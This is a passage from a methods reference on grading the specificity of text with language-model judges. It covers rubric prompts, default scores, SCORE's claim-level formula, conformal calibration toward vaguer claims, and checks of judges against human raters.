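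The benefit of asking for an explanation may also depend on the judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent. On harder comparisons, the drop was often large for weaker models, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the score cannot have influenced it. The attribute-based prompt's instructions put the analysis first, but its output format puts the score before the explanation. GPT-4o would therefore have given the score without first writing out an analysis. Many newer models reason before they write their answer, so the order probably matters less for them.

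For grading specificity, a list of quoted details is more useful than a general explanation. The judge can base its score on the list, and a person can check it against the text in seconds.

### Giving the judge a default score

Some rubrics give the judge a score to start from. One example comes from a side experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which studies whether models can predict their own behaviour. The experiment deliberately started with a bad rubric. It told the judge to rate an answer's verbosity from 0 to 4, but its six criteria described a helpful answer, such as directness, thoroughness and precision. Claude Opus 4.6 then revised the rubric over five rounds, using feedback from ten scored answers each time.

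In one run the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. Opus replaced the criteria with a scale on which 2 meant the right amount of detail for the question. It also told the judge to "Start from 2 as your default" and to choose another score only on clear evidence. Opus reported that in the next round the judge gave a 2 to three answers that humans had scored 1. It concluded that the judge was relying too heavily on the default, and made it easier to give a 1.

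The default also happened to match the data, because most of the human scores in the practice batches were 2 and most of the others were 1. If 70% of the scores were 2 and 30% were 1, a judge that always answered 2 would have a mean squared error of 0.3. The four verbosity runs that Zeng and colleagues describe ended with errors between 0.427 and 2.800 on 75 new answers. A default can make a judge look more accurate without making it better at telling texts apart. On a set of mostly vague texts, a default in the middle would push the scores too high.

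Another rule from the same experiment looks more useful for specificity. Opus added it for a version of the judge with extra training in predicting its own output. Before giving a score of 3 or 4, the judge had to find two places where the answer repeated the same information. Unlike a default, this rule requires the judge to check the text. Zeng and colleagues did not test it separately from the other changes.

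The run with the error of 2.800 went wrong partly because the rubric was unclear about what a high score meant. The judge treated 4 as meaning the most wordy. Opus tried several interpretations and ended with a rubric for overall quality. A specificity prompt can avoid this by stating that a higher score means more detail, not a better text.

### Averaging several scores

A single whole number hides how close the judge was to giving a different one. In *G-EVAL*, Liu and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by weighting each possible score by its probability:

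score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The weighted score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability, where the probability of a 3 is the probability that the judge's next word is "3". If the judge gives one text a 10% chance of a 2, 60% of a 3 and 30% of a 4, the weighted score is 3.2. If the probabilities for another text are 5%, 55% and 40%, its weighted score is 3.35. The judge's most likely answer is 3 for both texts, but the weighted scores separate them. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for 20 scores and used the share of each score as an estimate of its probability.

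Averaging a few scores works in much the same way. With the full prompt, Yamauchi and colleagues found that the mean of five GPT-4o scores correlated at 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.635 for one score produced without random sampling. Taking the median or the most common of the five gave 0.648 and 0.647, probably because both are usually whole numbers, while the mean keeps fractions.

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise and ties, but it cannot fix a bad definition. Under the path-based prompt, for example, an argument with an objection and a reply could get a high score every time, so the average would be high too.

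### Single scores or pairs

Pairwise comparison removes the need to define what a score of 3 means. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges' single scores with their choices between the same answers. It suggests that conflicts between the two arise because a judge scoring one text alone relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale.

Karadag and colleagues asked people to compare pairs for a similar reason, since people would have struggled to apply a numerical scale consistently across different kinds of images. But they had the models give single scores, because when the models compared pairs, swapping the order of the two explanations changed a model's answer in 17.2% to 33.2% of cases, depending on the model. Single scores also let them add a new system later without comparing it with all the old ones.

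Comparing the specificity of texts in pairs suits a study of two generators that answer the same questions, as long as the judge receives every pair in both orders. Nair and Wang needed an average for each of 301 values from a very large number of arguments, so single scores suit a study like theirs.

### An improved prompt, written for this reference

The prompt below is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it against human readers. It measures exact detail only.

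> Rate how much exact detail the passage gives about its main point, from 1 to 5. Do not score clarity, length, truth or persuasiveness. An exact detail picks out something particular where the passage could have stayed general, such as "on Tuesday" instead of "recently". First, state the main point in a few words. Then copy out each exact detail about it, word for word, listing a repeated detail only once. Do not count principles, opinions, objections or replies unless they contain an exact detail. Mark each detail with the kind of question it answers: (a) who or what, (b) when or where, (c) how much or how many, or (d) how. Give a 1 for no exact details, a 2 for one, a 3 for two or more of the same kind, a 4 for details of two kinds, and a 5 for details of three or four kinds. For example, "Noise at night is unfair, because everyone needs rest and neighbours should respect each other" scores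 1, and "Your neighbour played the drums until midnight on Friday, and you had work at six" scores 4. Give the main point, the marked list of details and the score, in that order.

Scored by hand with this prompt, the original argument about the friend gets a 1, and so does the version with the objection and reply. The version with Tuesday's events gets a 4 because it names a day and two objects. The prompt has no default score, and its two examples are each 15 words long. A researcher who needs finer distinctions can run the prompt five times with random sampling on and average the scores.

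The levels depend on kinds of detail so that a long list of names alone cannot reach the top of the scale, though this choice is debatable. In a field such as accounting, where nearly all the important details are amounts, the researcher should choose different kinds. A researcher can also measure how deeply an argument supports its claims, but as a separate score with its own name.

The prompt also gives full credit for invented details. If the friend never touched the lasagne, the argument still gets a 4.

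## Scoring the details one by one and checking that they are true

A judge has to check each detail against evidence to avoid giving credit for an invented lasagne. If it gives only a single overall score, nobody can see which details it checked. The alternative is to split the text into claims, ask the judge about the details in each one, and calculate the score from its answers.

### Splitting a text into claims

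A claim is one statement that someone can check by itself. For example, the made-up answer "Wildfires damage power lines in California, and by 2040 they will also close airports in Nevada" contains two claims, one about power lines and one about airports. The model that splits the answer has to replace "they" with "wildfires" in the second claim so that the judge can check it without the first.

Splitting lets a person see which detail lost the points. But an answer with eight claims and three judges needs 24 judgements, while a single overall score needs one. Splitting can also introduce errors. If the splitting model drops "by 2040", for example, the judges can't score the date.

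### How SCORE grades an answer

In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to grade advice about natural hazards. They built 1,412 questions from templates and gave each question an invented user with a job, a location and often a planning period. One user is a wastewater specialist in Richland, South Carolina, who is planning for the next 30 to 50 years and asks how ice storms affect coastal protection and buildings. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 answered the questions using five research abstracts that a search program picked from about 600,000 climate records.

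The grading has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A model extracts every mention of four kinds of detail: the type of hazard, the location, the timeline and the intensity.
3. Three judge agents label each kind of detail in each claim. "Yes" means that the claim gives the detail and the abstracts support it. "No" means that the claim gives it but the abstracts contradict it or don't confirm it. "N/a" means that the claim doesn't mention it.
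4. The majority label counts, with "yes" worth 1 and "no" worth 0.
5. A formula averages each kind of detail over the claims that mention it, then combines the four averages.

With H, L, T and I for the averages for hazard, location, timeline and intensity, the formula is:

specificity = (0.6 × H + 0.2 × L + 0.1 × T + 0.1 × I) / (total weight of the kinds of detail mentioned)

If no claim mentions a kind of detail, that kind is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Shomee and colleagues chose the weights themselves, because they thought the hazard and the location do most to tie a claim to a real risk.

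Suppose the abstracts describe wildfire damage in California but don't mention Nevada or 2040. In the made-up answer above, both claims name a supported hazard, so H is 1. Only one of the two locations, California, is supported, so L is 0.5. The date is unsupported, so T is 0. Neither claim gives an intensity, so intensity is left out of the calculation. The score is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.78.

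The voting formula has no rule for when the three judges return a "yes", a "no" and an "n/a". The judges also seem to have been three copies of one model, since each set of results lists only one judge model, and copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

### What the formula rewards

If the made-up answer stopped after "California", its score would rise from 0.78 to 1. Removing an unsupported detail should raise the score, but the formula can also score an answer with less supported detail above one with more. An answer that names only a supported hazard, such as "Wildfires damage power lines", scores 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. Adding a supported location and an unsupported date lowers the score to 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89.

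This happens because the formula excludes whatever the answer leaves out. The result is the weighted share of the given details that the abstracts support, and it depends little on how many details there are. Naming six supported counties scores no higher than naming one. Precision within a kind of detail doesn't count either. The judge's instructions accept any location in the right state, so "California", "San Diego County" and the wrong Californian county all score the same.

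A simple repair is to count a missing detail as 0 and always divide by the full weight, which is 1:

repaired score = 0.6 × H + 0.2 × L + 0.1 × T + 0.1 × I

Here are both scores for four possible answers:

| Details in the answer | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Supported hazard | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Supported hazard and location | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Supported hazard and location, unsupported date | 0.89 | 0.80 |
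| All four details, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repaired score ranks the full answer first and the bare answer last. But it gives 0.80 both to an answer that omits the date and to one that gives an unsupported date, so it doesn't penalise guessing. The original formula does penalise the guess, so it is better to report both the original score, which measures support, and the total weight of the details mentioned, which measures coverage. Their product is the repaired score, which for the answer with the unsupported date is 0.89 × 0.9, or 0.80.

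In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues similarly give long answers in fields such as law and medicine separate scores for precision (whether what the answer contains is accurate and relevant) and recall (whether it covers the required concepts). They take the requirements for each question from a reference answer, which avoids another problem with the repaired formula. That formula would deduct 0.1 for a missing date even on a question that may not need one, such as which parts of a bridge an ice storm could damage. A researcher without reference answers can decide in advance which details each type of question calls for.

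### What the SCORE results show

Wizwand's *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the average specificity scores:

| Generator | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 55% | 45% |

Shomee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o writes more detailed and specific answers than Gemini. Self-preference probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap is wider when Qwen3-8B is the judge. But the formula measures support, so the scores only show that the abstracts supported a larger weighted share of GPT-4o's details. Gemini could have given more details and had fewer of them confirmed. Counting the "n/a" labels would help show whether it did, and the specificity results can be downloaded from the code repository for *SCORE*.

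In another test, they changed the hazard or the location in a question and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. A generic answer would hardly change, because it suits any place. According to Wizwand, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, the similarity was 60% for GPT-4o's answers and 87% for Gemini's, which fits the view that Gemini was more generic. With Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, it was 66% for both, so this evidence that Gemini was vaguer depends on the evaluator.

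Some details that earn points come from the question or the user's profile, which often supply the hazard, location and timeline. The generator had instructions to work the profile into its answer. For example, the answer to the wastewater specialist mentions "the next 30 to 50 years". Such a phrase gains or loses points depending on what the search program found. In this case, the abstracts included a study of coastal flooding in the Canadian Arctic and a survey of hurricane damage in North Carolina, and none supported that range of years.

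A "no" also means "unsupported" rather than "false". The judge is given only five abstracts, so it has to answer "no" for a true detail if none of them mentions it.

### The human study

Shomee and colleagues recruited ten annotators and gave each of them ten question–answer pairs. Two people labelled every pair, so the study covered 50 pairs. The table shows how often their labels matched, with kappa for the two humans:

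| Detail | Two humans | Kappa, two humans | Human and GPT-4o | Human and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Timeline | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |

The study doesn't report kappa for the judges, but we can roughly estimate it from the human figures. For intensity, the two humans agreed 78% of the time with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. If chance agreement between a human and a judge was about the same, kappa was about 0.38 for GPT-4o and about 0 for Qwen3-8B. The same calculation for timeline gives about 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Qwen3-8B, and for hazard it gives about 0.5 for both.

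Timelines were hard to grade consistently. For example, the human annotators marked "30 to 50 years" as "yes" because the answer mentioned a timeline. GPT-4o marked it "n/a" on the grounds that the timeline was vague, and Qwen3-8B marked it "no" because the abstracts didn't contain that range. Qwen3-8B was right by the written definitions, so some of the disagreement with humans reflects human error. Annotators also treated hazards differently when an answer discussed several. Some considered only the hazard in the question, while others accepted any hazard the answer discussed.

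The annotators also gave one label per kind of detail for the whole answer, while the score uses labels for single claims, and the two can differ a lot. The hazard alone contributes 0.6 to the score, so if it were supported in every claim, no answer could score below 0.6. Gemini's average with Qwen3-8B as judge was 0.45, so this judge must have rejected the hazard in many claims. The human study doesn't show whether people would have rejected it in the same claims.

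### Why exact claims are more often wrong

A specific claim is at most as likely to be true as a general claim that it implies. If someone was born on 8 May 1994, they were born in 1994, but the reverse doesn't follow. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe this in terms of possible worlds, a term from philosophy for the ways things could be. A vaguer version of a claim is true in every possible world where the specific version is true, and in others as well, so it is safer to assert.

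This gives a model that isn't sure of its answer another option besides refusing to answer or adding "possibly". It can make a vaguer claim. Jiang and colleagues built a method for doing this and tested it with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Llama answers the question 100 times.
2. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group supplies the starting claim.
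3. A language model adds the other answers to the set a few at a time, beginning with those closest in meaning. If the top answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
4. As the set grows, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.

In the fourth step, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Without this framing, GPT-4o often wrote a claim that didn't cover the false answers.

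Jiang and colleagues asked a model where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its top answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The next version was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and a still vaguer one was anywhere in Ukraine.

To decide how vague the claims should be, the researchers then look for a threshold for the number of sampled answers that each claim must cover. They do this on half of the questions, for which they know the right answers. A statistical test keeps only thresholds that hold the error rate below a chosen limit, and the researchers check on the other half whether the limit holds. The method is called "conformal" because it uses known cases to set an error limit for new cases of the same kind. The guarantee applies to the error rate over many questions, so any single claim can still be wrong.

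### Measuring the precision lost

Jiang and colleagues measure imprecision by the threshold, so a claim that has to cover 90 of the 100 sampled answers counts as less precise than one that has to cover 40.

This threshold is convenient for controlling a model, but it is a poor measure of specificity. If 95 of the 100 answers to a question give the same year, a claim that names the year covers those 95 answers. If the answers to another question are spread over 60 cities, a claim may have to be as vague as "a city in Europe" to cover 95 of them. Both claims have the same threshold, but a reader learns far more from the first. To find out how much detail readers lose, a researcher would still have to grade the rewritten claims.

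### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues also used 4,289 questions with short answers from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On both sets, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and accuracy on the held-back questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, the held-back accuracy was close to the bottom of that range, which suggests that the method made the claims hardly any vaguer than the limit required.

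Jiang and colleagues also report that their small model became more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. But they changed the grading so that an answer didn't lose marks for being vaguer than the reference answer, whereas GPT-4o's score was for exact answers. The result shows how much accuracy a model can gain by being vague, but it isn't evidence that the small model knew more.

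On Natural Questions, they also simply asked Llama to make its claims less specific and more likely to be true. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy didn't match the level they asked for. Its claims were too vague when they asked for low confidence and too precise when they asked for high confidence.

They then trained versions of Llama to rewrite claims in one step, using 3,770 examples from the two question sets, and tried them on biographies. To score the results they used FActScore, which splits a text into claims and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. All the trained versions raised the score. One of them left the founding date of the United States alone at every confidence level. It treated the birthday of a man called Miguel Díaz differently:

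| Confidence required | Rewritten claim about his birth |
|---|---|
| Guess | 8 May 1994 |
| Somewhat confident | 1994 |
| Confident | "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" |

The last version tells the reader almost nothing, and it isn't clear how to check it. Jiang and colleagues note that trivial claims can inflate FActScore, and they filtered out such claims before scoring. A measure of the share of true claims still gives no credit for including the year or the day, so using it alone rewards vagueness, just as the lasagne prompt rewards invention.

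### Larger models and wrong specifics

People who aren't sure of a fact often fall back on a more general one without being asked. Someone who knows little about the cyclist Allan Peiper might say he was born in Australia instead of naming the state. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but say only what they have grounds to believe.

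They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check which names were in the training data. They took facts such as birthplaces, company headquarters and musicians' genres, then replaced the real names with similar-sounding invented ones. In the samples they checked, a typical real name appeared in the Pile at least a hundred times, and a typical invented name at most twice.

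The models' internal activity contained the information needed to fall back on a general claim, but the models rarely used it. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell real names from invented ones. For models with more than two billion parameters, it scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another classifier could predict whether a model's next words would be specific or general before the model wrote them. The models still mostly gave specific completions for invented people, for whom no specific birthplace could be correct.

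A model might give a wrong specific answer instead of a correct general one because its first word commits it to a specific answer. To rule that out, Srinivas and colleagues gave the models finished completions and measured how likely each completion was under each model. Correct general completions were more likely than wrong specific ones under smaller models, but less likely under larger models. In the larger models, the gap grew when the prompt contained more background about the person.

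Part of this preference may have little to do with knowledge. The general completions included phrases such as "his birthplace", and people rarely write that a man was born in his birthplace. A model that predicts ordinary text well should give the phrase a low probability whoever the man is. Srinivas and colleagues offer a related explanation, that internet text is usually specific. The Pythia models also date from 2023 and were not trained as assistants, so newer chatbots may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing a small generator with a large one, since the large one may get a higher specificity grade partly because it is more likely to guess.

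This study's grading method is worth copying. The judge, DeepSeek-R1 32B, labelled each completion separately for truth and for specificity. If the reference answer was Victoria, "Australia" counted as true but less specific. Its labels matched the human annotators' labels 94.1% of the time for truth and 87.4% of the time for specificity. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which may account for much of the second figure because most completions were specific.

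### Grading claims about a model's internal activity

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports the same trade-off in a very different kind of text. Anthropic researchers trained a model to describe in words the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 at one point in a text. A second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and a better reconstruction earns the description a higher reward. The training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false ones.

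To study the errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the generator on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then split each description into claims that it could check against the passage. It judged whether the passage supported each claim and how specific the claim was. The claims ranged over three levels:

- **Theme:** the passage concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty.
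- **Named thing:** it mentions a Korean historical figure called Jungjong.
- **Exact detail:** it contains a particular quotation.

The passages supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were related to the passage. One description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that fitted the passage's subject but wasn't named in it. A judge grading specificity alone would count that title as a good exact detail, and the error is harder for a reader to notice because the title fits the subject.

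Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that could separate true claims from false ones. They compared the descriptions for the last ten positions in each text, where each position is a word or piece of a word. Claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect was too noisy to be much use for judging single claims. In practice, they read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to details that recur.

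They say Haiku 4.5 is generally reliable at this task but puts some claims in the wrong category, and they give no agreement figure. Their check covers only claims about the passage. The descriptions are meant to reveal what Claude Opus 4.6 represents internally, and the judge has no passage against which to check claims about that.

### Putting a truth grade beside the specificity grade

A model can raise its specificity grade by guessing, so its text also needs a truth grade. Both grades can come from the same list of details. The judge first copies out each exact detail, then receives the evidence and marks each one as supported, contradicted or not found. SCORE uses the label "no" for both contradicted details and those not found, but a contradicted date is an error, while a date that the evidence doesn't mention may only need a better source.

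Suppose one generator gives 10 exact details per answer, of which the evidence supports 9, and another gives 20, of which it supports 12. The second is more specific and has more supported details, but it also has eight unsupported details per answer, compared with one for the first. A researcher who plans to check every detail might prefer the second, while an emergency planner who has no time to check should prefer the first. If they saw only a single combined score, neither could see this difference and choose accordingly.

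The evidence has to suit the text. For the arguments about the friend who eats your food, the natural evidence is the dilemma itself, which doesn't mention Tuesday, a lasagne or a bike. The version with Tuesday's events would keep its 4 for exact detail, but the judge would mark all three details "not found", so the researcher would know that the model made them up. For some texts, such as claims about what a model is representing internally, there is no evidence to give the judge. The researcher can then grade only specificity, and should report that nobody has checked whether the details are true.

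## Checking the scores against human readers

A truth check can catch an invented lasagne, but it can't establish whether readers would call a text specific when the judge gives it a 4. To find that out, a researcher has to ask some readers:

1. Choose texts that range from very vague to very specific.
2. Have several people score them without seeing the judge's scores or each other's.
3. Measure how far the people agree.
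4. Compare the judge's scores with theirs.

The result of the fourth step is hard to interpret without the third. A judge that matches people on 56% of texts is doing badly if people match each other on 90%, but perhaps quite well if people match each other on only 45%.

### Designing the comparison

If nearly all the texts deserve the same score, they are hard to rank. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports this problem with a model's answers, which a judge and 16 experts mostly scored near the top of the scale. A random sample of one generator's output can easily have the same problem.

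The usual remedy is to sort the texts by a rough first score and take some from each part of the range. D'Antonio and colleagues did this with SpeciTeller. They took 40 sentences from the documentation for Ansible and 40 from the documentation for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each set included sentences from the bottom, middle and top of SpeciTeller's scores.

Such a sample produces higher agreement than ordinary text would, because extreme cases are easy to tell apart. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which chose 300 texts in this way, warns that its agreement figures apply only to that subset. Researchers can estimate agreement on ordinary text by weighting each group by its real share. Such a sample also tends to favour the tool that did the sorting, so SpeciTeller probably had an advantage in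 D'Antonio and colleagues' comparison.

The texts used to check a judge should come from the generator it will grade. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, trained a model to write coaching feedback from videos of rock climbers. They checked their judge on reference feedback taken from human experts' comments, then used the judge to grade the model's feedback. If the model's feedback was vaguer or stranger than the experts', the check may not have covered it.

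Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with human scores on 40 texts, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible true values) runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. With 200 texts, it runs from about 0.50 to 0.68.

Human readers and the model judge need the same instructions and the same answer options. D'Antonio and colleagues gave both almost the same wording, including the same contrast between "Restart the service" and a sentence naming the service, the command and the machine.

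### How far people agree about specificity

People often disagree about specificity, even with a written definition. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates how specific a prompt is, meaning how many requirements it sets. For example, a request for an adventure story is more specific than a request for a story. Four people with bachelor's degrees compared 50 pairs of prompts and decided which prompt in each pair was more specific, or whether the two were equal.

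On average, two of these people gave the same answer 45.3% of the time. Guessing among three answers would give 33.3%, so after correcting for chance as kappa does, their agreement was:

(0.453 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.18

This assumes that raters who were guessing would choose each of the three answers equally often. If the raters favoured one answer, chance agreement was higher and the corrected figure is lower still.

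Bhuiya and colleagues, however, report substantial overall consensus, on 78% of the pairs. At least three of the four people agreed on 52%, and on another 26%, two people answered "equal" and the other two both chose the same prompt. The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because four people guessing at random would produce one of these two patterns 48% of the time.

Their better evidence is that the raters split two against two over which prompt was more specific on only one pair. Guessing would produce about four such splits. Many of the disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to count.

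Rai and Kovashka got a similar result with a four-level scale. Feedback scores 1 if it is vague, such as "The shot could be improved", 2 if it mentions either a movement or its quality, 3 if it connects the two, and 4 if it also explains when or why the problem occurs. Two of the paper's authors scored 30 pieces of feedback, then dropped six that contained only corrections. On the remaining 24, their weighted kappa was 0.28. They gave the same score to 13 and differed by one point on eight of the other 11.

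The three non-experts who scored D'Antonio and colleagues' 80 sentences did no better overall. On the Ansible sentences, for example, their weighted kappas were only about 0.20 to 0.30.

Agreement was much higher in the data that Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, used to test judges. The data consist of 17,509 short comments by students on what they had found confusing or interesting in a class. Four trained annotators who knew the subjects scored them from 1 to 4, with an average weighted kappa of 0.668 between pairs of annotators. Their rubric came from a decision tree:

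- **1:** the student names nothing, as in "none for this class".
- **2:** the comment is about organisation, such as homework or exams, and not about course content.
- **3:** it is about course content but lacks specific details.
- **4:** it gives specific details about course content.

Deciding whether a comment is about homework is easier than deciding how specific it is. Only the step from 3 to 4 concerns exact detail, so much of the annotators' agreement could have come from the easier steps. Their training and knowledge of the subject probably helped too.

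Simple questions can produce high agreement in other kinds of grading. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people marked whether software designs met each criterion on a list. They agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions, with a kappa of 0.75, and a single model judgement agreed with a person on 89.9%. The question also has to be clear, since the annotators for SCORE answered yes-or-no questions too but agreed on only 52% of timelines.

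### How closely judges match people

The judge in Bhuiya and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1-mini, matched the pooled human answers 56.3% of the time. That is higher than the 45.3% agreement between people, but the two figures are not comparable because the judge's prompt did not allow "equal" as an answer. If the comparison included pairs that people had called equal, the judge could not get those pairs right. If the comparison excluded them, guessing would score 50%, and 56.3% is only slightly better. Bhuiya and colleagues don't say whether they included these pairs.

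The study offers some support for using the judge to detect large differences between whole systems, even though the judge is weak on single pairs. Bhuiya and colleagues used their tool to arrange prompts in a tree, with more specific prompts further down, and built a second tree with a standard method that captures mainly topic. The tool's tree matched people's answers 66.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the standard method's tree. With GPT-5.1-mini as the judge, the figures were 68.3% and 52.7%, which put the two trees in the same order.

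Rai and Kovashka counted a judge's score as correct if it was within half a point of the average of the two authors' scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was correct on 17 of the 24 pieces of feedback (70.8%). Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, was correct on nine (37.5%).

This test is easier to pass where the people disagreed. If one person gave a 2 and the other a 3, their average is 2.5, so both 2 and 3 count as correct. With eight such disagreements, a judge that picked scores at random would be correct on about eight of the 24 pieces, one fewer than Phi-4. GPT-4o-mini clearly beat random guessing, but a judge that always gave the most common score might have too. Rai and Kovashka don't report that comparison.

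Elaraby and Litman compared judges with older methods that learn from scored examples. Their judges were three small open models, and these are the weighted kappas with human scores:

| Method | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on scored comments | 0.658 |
| Mistral 8B, with three similar scored comments in the prompt | 0.624 |
| Mistral 8B, rubric only | 0.595 |
| Qwen 7B, rubric only | 0.559 |
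| Llama 3.1 8B, rubric only | 0.552 |
| Most common score among the ten most similar comments | 0.506 |

Elaraby and Litman trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on 6,680 scored comments from other courses. It agreed with the human annotators almost as closely as they agreed with each other. A judge's main advantage is that it doesn't need a collection of scored comments, but Mistral's best result did depend on one, because a search program chose its three examples from the same 6,680 comments. When every judge got the same fixed examples, all three judges did worse than with no examples.

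Asking Mistral to reason before scoring also lowered its result when it had only the rubric, from 0.595 to 0.556. These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so a current judge might do better than DistilBERT. Even so, the study gives researchers who already have thousands of scored texts good reason to try a trained predictor first.

D'Antonio and colleagues tested four model judges and three other tools on their 80 sentences. The table gives each one's rank correlation with the three raters' pooled scores. The sign for GranuScore is reversed, so a positive figure means finer wording went with higher human scores.

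| Scorer | Ansible | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.481 | 0.673 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 0.594 |
| SpeciTeller | 0.480 | 0.715 |
| Later version of Ko and colleagues' predictor | 0.480 | 0.448 |
| GranuScore | 0.612 | 0.017 |

The largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was no better overall than the smaller ones. Qwen3 14B beat the other three judges by more than chance would easily explain on Ansible, but not on GitHub. SpeciTeller, from 2015, had the highest correlation on GitHub, though it probably benefited from having been used to help choose the sentences. Most of these figures are very uncertain because there were only 40 sentences from each source. The interval for Qwen3 14B on GitHub, for example, runs from 0.352 to 0.807.

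SpeciTeller's scores also diverged from human scores at the top of the scale. When D'Antonio and colleagues split the Ansible sentences into five groups by SpeciTeller score, the top group had a lower average human score than the two groups below it. A researcher who used SpeciTeller to pick the most specific Ansible sentences would therefore have missed sentences that people rated as more specific.

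### Comparing the judge with one more person

Most studies average the human scores or take their median, then compare the model judge's scores with the result. Pooling cancels out some individual quirks, so the pooled score is easier to match than one person's. A judge can therefore agree with the pooled score more closely than people agree with each other without being a better reader. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives this warning about its own results, in which two experts agreed on one quality with a kappa of 0.40, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average.

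A fairer test gives people the same advantage by comparing each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. The result shows how well one more person would match the pool, and the judge has to do at least as well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to three earlier studies in which judges rated software text, such as summaries of code. In all three, the original study's best judge fell short of the human raters overall.

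He and colleagues also looked separately at texts on which people disagreed. Some model judges seemed to beat people there, but partly because the researchers picked texts whose human scores differed, which is bound to make people look inconsistent. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the other people.

The fairer test doesn't always go against the judge. In the study of managerial decisions, pairs of experts had an average rank correlation of only 0.158, while the judge reached 0.715 with the average of all 16. If every pair of experts were equally correlated, one expert's expected correlation with the average of *k* others would be:

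r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this gives about 0.34. Pooling explains part of the gap between 0.158 and 0.715, but the judge still did better than a typical expert would have.

For specificity, D'Antonio and colleagues report each judge's correlation with each rater, and the results depend heavily on the rater. On GitHub sentences, the four judges' correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.822 with rater C, but from 0.028 to 0.119 with rater A. A researcher who had recruited only one of these raters would have concluded that the judges were good or useless, depending on whether the rater was C or A.

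Each judge's correlation with a single rater, averaged over the three raters, was between 0.41 and 0.55, which is higher than nearly all the kappas between people. But kappa counts one person's harsher grading as disagreement and a rank correlation doesn't, so the judges may not have agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. Calculating the same measure for both would settle this.

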